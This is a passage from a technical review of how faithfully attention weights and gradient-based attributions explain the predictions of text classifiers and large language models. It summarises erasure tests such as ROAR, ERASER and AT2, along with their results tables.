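Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also find the usual objection too weak. They argue that with a single trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is unambiguous. The experimenter replaced some words, and this changed the model's output. Asking what the output would have been if the model had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

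Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. When an input is unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant the explanation to include, such as the random seed and the model's prior (the tendencies it has before it learns the task). Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

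They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the experimenter replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and records the change in output. Every score therefore depends on the model's output for an input containing only the mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Suppose two models trained with different random seeds both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. The importance of "good" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

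This argument is strongest when little of the input remains. A review missing one of its 179 tokens is still much like the reviews in the training data, so the argument applies more to sufficiency scores, which may keep only 1% of a text, than to leave-one-out importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights can also vary with the random seed, even on intact texts, so a heatmap can be misaligned in the same sense.

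### Five ways to remove a token

If strange inputs distort the results, removing tokens in a way that disturbs the model less should help. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and SST-2. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They reasoned that if the same tokens are gone, any difference in accuracy comes from the method.

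| Method | What happens to a removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Its attention weights become zero and the rest are rescaled | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | It disappears and the text gets shorter | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes all zeros | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
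| Marginalising | A language model suggests replacements, and the classifier's predictions are averaged over them | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The attention mask uses the same arithmetic as Serrano and Smith's zeroing, but it applies throughout a transformer instead of in one final layer, so the remaining vectors contain no information from the removed token. The mask did well in Hase and colleagues' tests, which gives some support to the view that zeroing with rescaling is a mild intervention, though they did not test recurrent classifiers.

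The poor result for marginalising is harder to interpret. This method produces the most natural text of the five, but a word suggested by the language model can change the meaning. If the model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "great", a negative review may look positive, and accuracy falls even though the text isn't strange. The comparison was also uneven, because Hase and colleagues took the majority prediction over ten random removals per text for the other four methods, but used only one for marginalising because it was so slow.

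### Training on shortened texts

Changing the training worked better than any of these methods. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on reduced inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods they retested almost disappeared. On complete texts, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average.

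The table shows, in percentage points, how the change affected comprehensiveness, which is how far the predicted class's probability falls without the chosen tokens. A random search produced the explanations by trying many sets of tokens for each text and keeping the one with the best score.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with reduced texts | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with reduced texts |
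|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

The largest fall is 24.16 points, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs can strongly affect these scores, because it is easier to find a set of tokens whose removal pushes an unprepared model to an extreme. Some of the fall may also reflect a real change in what the model relies on. A model trained to answer from a random 5% of the words learns not to depend on any particular word, so removing a few should affect it less.

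Training on reduced texts also changed which explanation methods did better. For ordinary models on SNLI, LIME had a sufficiency score of 20.0, where lower is better. Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always leads to the same prediction, scored 11.9. For models trained on reduced texts, LIME did better, scoring 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. A ranking's success in a deletion test can therefore depend on how the model handles strange inputs, and the same could be true of attention. Hase and colleagues did not rank tokens by attention weight, so their results don't show whether this training would improve or worsen attention's score.

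Other proposals leave the model as it is. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many implementations replace tokens with a neutral stand-in to keep the length of the text stable. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which erase part of each token's embedding. In soft comprehensiveness, a token with importance 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 keeps each entry of its embedding with probability 0.1. This avoids gaps in the text, but an embedding missing about nine tenths of its entries may be just as unfamiliar to the model.

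*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter, accepting an intervention as valid only if the model's training included the kind of input it produces or explicitly prepared the model for it. Leave-one-out deletion, permutation and zeroing in the 2019 papers would all fail this condition. It makes sense for inputs that are mostly empty, but it seems too strict for a long review with one word missing.

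### Retraining after each round of masking

Madsen and colleagues adapted ROAR to text and, unlike Hase and colleagues, included attention. They used eight of Jain and Wallace's datasets and the same kind of recurrent classifier.

ROAR has a weakness when a text contains the same evidence twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation may correctly rank "great" first. After "great" is gone, a retrained model can still classify the review from "liked", so the ranking looks no better than a random one. Madsen and colleagues therefore rank the words again after every round:

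1. Train the classifier and rank the words of each text.
2. Replace the top 10% with a mask token, which keeps the length of the text the same.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and rank the remaining words with it.
4. Mask another 10% and repeat until every word is masked.

On the artificial data with 16 features, this procedure matched the correct order of removal and ordinary ROAR did not.

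They summarise each ranking in one number. Let $p_i$ be the classifier's performance after round $i$ when the ranking chooses the words, $b_i$ its performance when the words are chosen at random, and $b_I$ its performance when every word is masked. With equal steps, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \big[(b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1} - p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \big[(b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1} - b_I)\big]}$$

A ranking that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that eliminated all performance at the first step would score close to 100%. The table gives the scores for the recurrent classifier, averaged over five random seeds.

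| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two supporting sentences | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
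| bAbI, three supporting sentences | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention does much better here than in the earlier tests. It has the highest score on five of the eight datasets and is clearly behind only on SST. It also scores higher than the plain gradient on all eight, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all but IMDB, SNLI and SST. When attention and the gradient disagree, as Jain and Wallace often found, attention is at least as good a guide to informative words by this measure.

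Part of attention's lead may come from a flaw in the test. Madsen and colleagues compute the gradient-based rankings for the correct label, so the choice of masked words can reveal that label. If the ranking masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, a retrained model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a similar problem with images, where a retrained model predicts the class from the pattern of the mask. Such leaks make a ranking look worse than it is, but they probably affect attention less, because attention weights come from the text alone. A leak would produce negative scores like those on SNLI, where models did better after the supposedly important words were masked than after random words were.

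Another reason SNLI is a weak test is that Madsen and colleagues mask only the first sentence, and the second is often enough to guess the answer. With the first sentence completely masked, performance was still 67%, compared with 78% on the full input, so the scores for that dataset reflect differences within a narrow range.

The results also depend on the number of words masked in each round. When Madsen and colleagues masked one word at a time, up to a total of ten, integrated gradients went from the best ranking on IMDB to the worst. Attention still did better than random masking in that test.

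Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates a type of model on a task, because each round uses a new classifier. High scores for attention show that it tends to find informative words, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had also found when they used its weights to guide a simpler model. The scores don't show whether a particular classifier relied on those words for a particular prediction. Serrano and Smith did test particular classifiers, and the ranking that did best in their tests, gradient times attention, isn't among the four in the table. Their finding that attention often misranks the vectors in a trained model is compatible with attention's high scores in the later test.

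*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a way to test a single model without retraining it. The method adds masked texts to the model's fine-tuning, its final training on the task, so the model has already been trained on masked text when it is tested. The test masks words in rounds, ranks the remaining words again after each round, and checks that the masked text still resembles the training data. The method cannot be used on the 2019 classifiers as they stand, because their training included no masks.

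## Do the findings hold for transformers and large language models?

Most of the 2019 classifiers had a single attention layer above a recurrent encoder, so each token in a text had one attention weight. Transformers, such as BERT and today's large language models, have many attention layers, each with several heads that compute their own weights. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, and in every head each position in the text has a weight for every position. For a text of 122 tokens, that makes about 2.1 million attention weights. A heatmap needs one number per token, so a test of attention as an explanation of a transformer also tests the method used to combine the weights.

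### One ranking from many heads and layers

Within a head, the output at position $i$ is again a weighted sum:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ from the layer below, $f$ is a learned linear transformation, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to 1 over $j$. The layer then adds $x_i$, the vector already at position $i$, to the combined output of its heads. This shortcut, called a residual connection, is not reflected in raw attention weights, yet it carries a token's own information upwards even if every head puts all its weight on other positions.

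In the upper layers, each $x_j$ also mixes information from many tokens, as the vectors from recurrent encoders did in 2019. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for both effects. Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions in neighbouring layers. It averages the heads in each layer, gives half of the total to the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices from the top layer down to the first:

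$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads a text with two positions, the word "dull" and a summary marker whose final vector feeds the classifier. In the first layer, the marker's weight on "dull" is 0.8, which the adjustment changes to 0.4, and the weight of "dull" on itself is 0.6, which becomes 0.8. In the second layer, the marker's weight on "dull" is only 0.1, which becomes 0.05, and its adjusted weight on itself is 0.95. The rollout weight on "dull" is then $0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.42$, about four times its raw weight in the second layer. The other method, attention flow, treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from "dull" to the marker, which is 0.45 here.

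Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and correlated the effects with the attention rankings at each layer. This replacement test is similar to leave-one-out importance.

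| Ranking | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the top layer, rollout and flow did much better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single token, did about as well as either. Rollout and flow also barely improved on raw attention when DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified the sentiment of SST sentences. The correlation with gradients in the top layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

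*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods, rollout and flow, only with raw attention. It proposes a method that uses gradients to produce a separate heatmap for each class. Rollout and flow cannot do this because they use only the attention weights, which are the same for every class.

A simple way to add gradients resembles the product of gradient and attention that did best in Serrano and Smith's removal test. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, build on a formula of this kind from Barkan and colleagues:

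$$M_k = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{lh} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(G_k^{lh}\big)$$

$A^{lh}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $G_k^{lh}$ holds the gradients of the score for class $k$ with respect to those weights, and $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. ReLU sets negative gradients to zero, so only weights that support class $k$ count. The 2019 classifiers were linear above their attention weights, but in a transformer, changing a weight in one layer changes everything above it, so the product is only a local approximation.

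Most tests of large language models use simpler heatmaps, either an average over all heads and layers or the weights from the last layer. Research on pruning, which shrinks models by removing parts of them, casts doubt on both choices. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that up to 33% of attention layers can be removed with little loss of accuracy. In one experiment it cites, removing eight of Mistral 7B's 32 attention layers lowered average accuracy only from 0.703 to 0.697. The later layers tend to be the most dispensable. An average gives such layers as much influence as the others, and a last-layer heatmap may come entirely from a layer that hardly affects the model's accuracy.

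### Large weights on tokens that contribute little

The size of a token's contribution to a head's output is the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, which depends on both the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the transformed vector $f(x_j)$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the weights and vector lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that BERT adds to every text, as well as commas and full stops, had very large attention weights, but their transformed vectors were short, so they generally contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker that separates two passages and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

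Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75, while rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show. In a German-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words to their translations more accurately with the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ than with the weights alone.

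These results help explain why Clark and colleagues had earlier found that changing the large weights on the separator hardly affects BERT's predictions. They had suggested that a head puts its weight there when the text contains nothing relevant to its function. If the separator's vector is nearly zero, the head then adds almost nothing to the residual connection.

In the 2019 classifiers, removing a heavily weighted item could be harmless because its vector was close to the average of the others. If the vector is close to zero instead, rescaling the remaining weights can have a large effect. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of zero. Setting its weight to zero changes nothing if the other weights stay the same. But if they are rescaled to sum to 1, each becomes ten times as large, and so does the head's output. The separator's large weight had limited the output, even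 though the separator contributed no information. Attention zeroing with rescaling could therefore make the separator look important, while a test without rescaling would make it look irrelevant.

An attention sink is a position that attracts heavy weights regardless of its content. In large language models, the sink is often the first token. Most of these models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so more positions can attend to the early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow would be biased towards a decoder's early tokens unless researchers correct for this.

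The bias appears even if a model's attention favors no token. In a two-layer example with a 100-token text, every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. Ignoring residual connections, rollout from the last position gives the first token a weight of 5.2% and the last token 0.01%. A high rank for the first token in such a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of its effect on the prediction.

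### An attention layer on top of BERT

Some early results for transformers came from the baselines in ERASER, the explanation benchmark that introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues passed BERT's vectors through a recurrent network and then a single attention layer, and tested that layer rather than BERT's own attention heads. Their model is therefore the kind of classifier used in 2019, with a better encoder. For two datasets with very long texts, they replaced BERT with fixed word vectors. The table covers the other five datasets and includes random rankings for comparison.

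| Dataset | Comp., attention | Comp., gradient | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., gradient | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
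| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

Gradients scored better than attention on all seven datasets for comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of deleting the top tokens. Deletion had also favoured gradients in 2019. Attention scored better on five of the seven for sufficiency, which measures the effect of keeping only the top tokens, but its lead was small. On FEVER and CoS-E, attention's scores on both measures were close to those of a random ranking.

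LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, which isn't surprising because its scores, like the test, come from altering the text. On six datasets, attention agreed better than gradients with the words people marked as evidence. On one of them, a set of articles about medical trials, attention matched the human evidence far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002. DeYoung and colleagues see this pattern as support for the view that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

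A model can also score well on both measures for reasons unrelated to its explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when a text has been shortened for the test and then changes the model's output. On one dataset, attention's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.13 to 0.61 while the model's performance on the task stayed at 58.2.

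### Keeping the top fifth of the tokens

The most extensive comparison in large language models is in a preprint, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). It tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News. For each of 500 examples per task, the researchers ranked the tokens by attention (averaged over all heads and layers) or by gradient. They kept the top 20% and removed the rest, so the test measures sufficiency and doesn't show what happens when the top tokens are missing.

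They measure how much of the model's original score remains:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score for the original prediction on the full text, $s(x_r)$ is the score with only the chosen tokens, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score for a prompt with no text. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with no text, so the retained share is $0.22/0.28 \approx 0.79$.

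For comparison, Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 50% is chance level.

They remove the other tokens either by deleting them or by what they call retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other examples, excluding words that reveal a label. Infill keeps the text at its original length but makes it unnatural. For example, the film review might become "gorgeous a seductive an". The table gives win rates in per cent.

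| Model | SST-2, attention, deletion | SST-2, gradient, deletion | IMDB, attention, deletion | IMDB, attention, infill | e-SNLI, attention, deletion | e-SNLI, attention, infill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 | 85.2 | 74.0 |
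| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 71.1 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 63.7 | 65.5 |

On SST-2 with deletion, attention beat gradients in all seven models. Across all four tasks, it did so in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Attention fell below chance (50%) in 4 of the 28 and gradients in 14. Some of these values are too close to 50% to distinguish from chance, since Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points on either side. One attention result and eight gradient results are more than 5.5 points below chance.

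Keeping tokens is a different test from removing them, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 removal tests, in which gradients outperformed attention. Attention had already done better at keeping tokens in ERASER. Its lead here also partly reflects a weak baseline. Basu and Chakraborty compare attention only with gradients, not with the product of the two, and the gradients sometimes failed badly. For several short film reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked the opening "a" highest and missed adjectives such as "gorgeous", with a win rate of 0%.

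The method of removing tokens can change the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill, while the gradient's hardly moved (83.7% and 83.4%). Deletion would suggest that the two rankings are equally good, whereas infill would suggest that attention is worse than a random choice. Such a large change was unusual. In 5 of the 28 combinations, changing the method moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. On IMDB, infill raised attention's win rate in four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80% of a long review damages it so much that even well-chosen tokens lose their advantage.

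Basu and Chakraborty also tried a third method, replacing the other tokens with an unknown-word marker. With this method, GPT-2's win rate for attention on SST-2 was 12.9%, compared with 59.8% for deletion on the same 100 examples. They set the method aside because it produces degenerate outputs in models of this kind. However, the random token sets were surrounded by the same markers, so meaningless outputs should have moved the win rate towards 50%, not far below it.

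The wording of the prompt also mattered, at least for GPT-2. On SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts, and with the shortest prompt the gradient did better. With one of these prompts, GPT-2 classified only 52% of the sentences correctly, barely better than guessing, so that result is a poor guide to models that can do the task.

Attention's advantage over gradients was also less clear in BERT. On IMDB, tokens chosen by gradient were significantly better than random ones in 57.4% of reviews, compared with 33.2% for attention. On SST-2, neither ranking was significantly better than random for any sentence.

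For closed models, researchers usually have no attention weights to test, but they can still run erasure tests on the visible output. Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the written reasoning of ten models accessed through their providers' interfaces. Raw scores and win rates led to different verdicts in 44% of 120 comparisons, and nearly all of these cases had a high raw score but a win rate of 55% or less. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on SST, removing the supposedly important steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the win rate was only 20% because removing random steps usually did more damage.

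### Removing tokens at random rates

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These keep or erase each token's whole embedding at random, with probabilities based on the token's importance score, which avoids a fixed cut-off such as 20%.

Earlier versions of these tests had a flaw. If one method gives higher scores overall, it keeps more tokens, and its sufficiency improves even if its ranking doesn't. On IMDB reviews, attention kept an average of 17 tokens and random scores kept 80. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power chosen so that the average becomes a target $\pi$:

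$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, leaves their order unchanged but lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.36. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results in one number, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift, relative to the shift when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both of their measures.

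The attention heatmap consists of the raw weights from the last layer. The table shows the comprehensiveness scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the last two datasets, the models write longer answers instead of choosing a label.

| Dataset | Llama, attention | Llama, gradient | Llama, random | Mistral, attention | Mistral, gradient | Mistral, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.433 | 0.399 | 0.412 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.420 |
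| SST-2 | 0.296 | 0.290 | 0.312 | 0.336 | 0.374 | 0.466 |
| BoolQ | 1.574 | 2.221 | 1.888 | 0.471 | 0.498 | 0.403 |
| TellMeWhy (questions about stories) | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.622 | 0.632 | 0.608 | 0.592 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 0.785 | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.633 | 0.481 | 0.615 |

Attention beats the plain gradient in six of the ten comparisons and loses to random scores in three. For Llama, attention averages 0.768 and the gradient 0.878, but BoolQ causes this difference. Scores on BoolQ exceed 1 because partly erased prompts shifted the output more than completely erased ones did. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.567 and the gradient 0.543.

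On sufficiency, attention beat random scores in all ten comparisons and the gradient in five. This differs from ERASER, where attention did worse than gradients when the top tokens were removed and usually better when they were kept. The results don't contradict each other, though, because the attention weights were so different. ERASER's weights came from one layer that supplied the classifier's whole input, whereas Huang and Chan's came from the last of Llama's many layers.

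In Huang and Chan's tests, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. They cannot tell whether this is because the models need more context than a few important tokens provide or because the methods misrank the top tokens.

Huang and Chan also propose a method, Grad-ELLM, which multiplies a token's attention by its value vector (the vector that the head adds up) and by the gradient of the output, so it includes the information about a token's contribution that raw attention leaves out. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness in both models, at 0.919 for Llama and 0.520 for Mistral, but its average sufficiency was slightly below that of raw attention in both. They acknowledge that Grad-ELLM suits tests of whole score distributions better than tests that depend on the order of the top few tokens.

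### Learning which heads matter

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use erasure tests to learn how much each head should count when combining attention weights. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and gives the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head puts high weights on the three field-goal distances in the answer, while two others give more weight to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

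Their method, AT2, assigns each head $h$ in layer $l$ a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$. The score of a source $i$, which can be a token or a whole sentence, is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i)$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that the head gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and hid a random half of the sources, on average, 32 times in each. They then fitted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources would predict how probable the original answer still was. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards the same coefficients work for new texts.

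The test hides sources by applying an attention mask in every head and layer. This was one of the two removal methods that did best in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They measured how much less probable the answer became without the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both gradients and average attention on these measures, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task itself.

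AT2 had an advantage over gradients and average attention because its training used the same kind of removal as the test. A fairer comparison is with a separate linear model for each text, fitted directly to the effects of removing its sources. That approach needs many new runs of the language model for every answer, and AT2 performed about as well as versions that used a substantial number of runs. The attention weights of a large language model therefore contain much of the information needed to predict the effects of removal. But the same weight can be very informative in one head and almost uninformative in another, and a heatmap that averages the heads hides this difference.

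The scores were also useful for shortening prompts. Each HotpotQA question needs information from two passages, and most of the others in the prompt are distractions. Dropping the passages with the lowest AT2 scores improved the models' answers more than dropping those with the lowest average attention.

Attention heads can also be combined to match human judgement. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict from BERT's last-layer attention which words people would mark as evidence, though for two of the three datasets a language model had marked the training examples. The network agreed with human annotators better than thirteen other methods did, with an F1 of 0.473 on hate speech compared with 0.396 for the best of the others. Mihaila considers agreement with people a more principled standard than erasure, because deleting tokens produces unnatural text.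 However, agreement with people measures plausibility, and Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between a ranking's overlap with human evidence and its erasure win rate when they tested three language models on e-SNLI.
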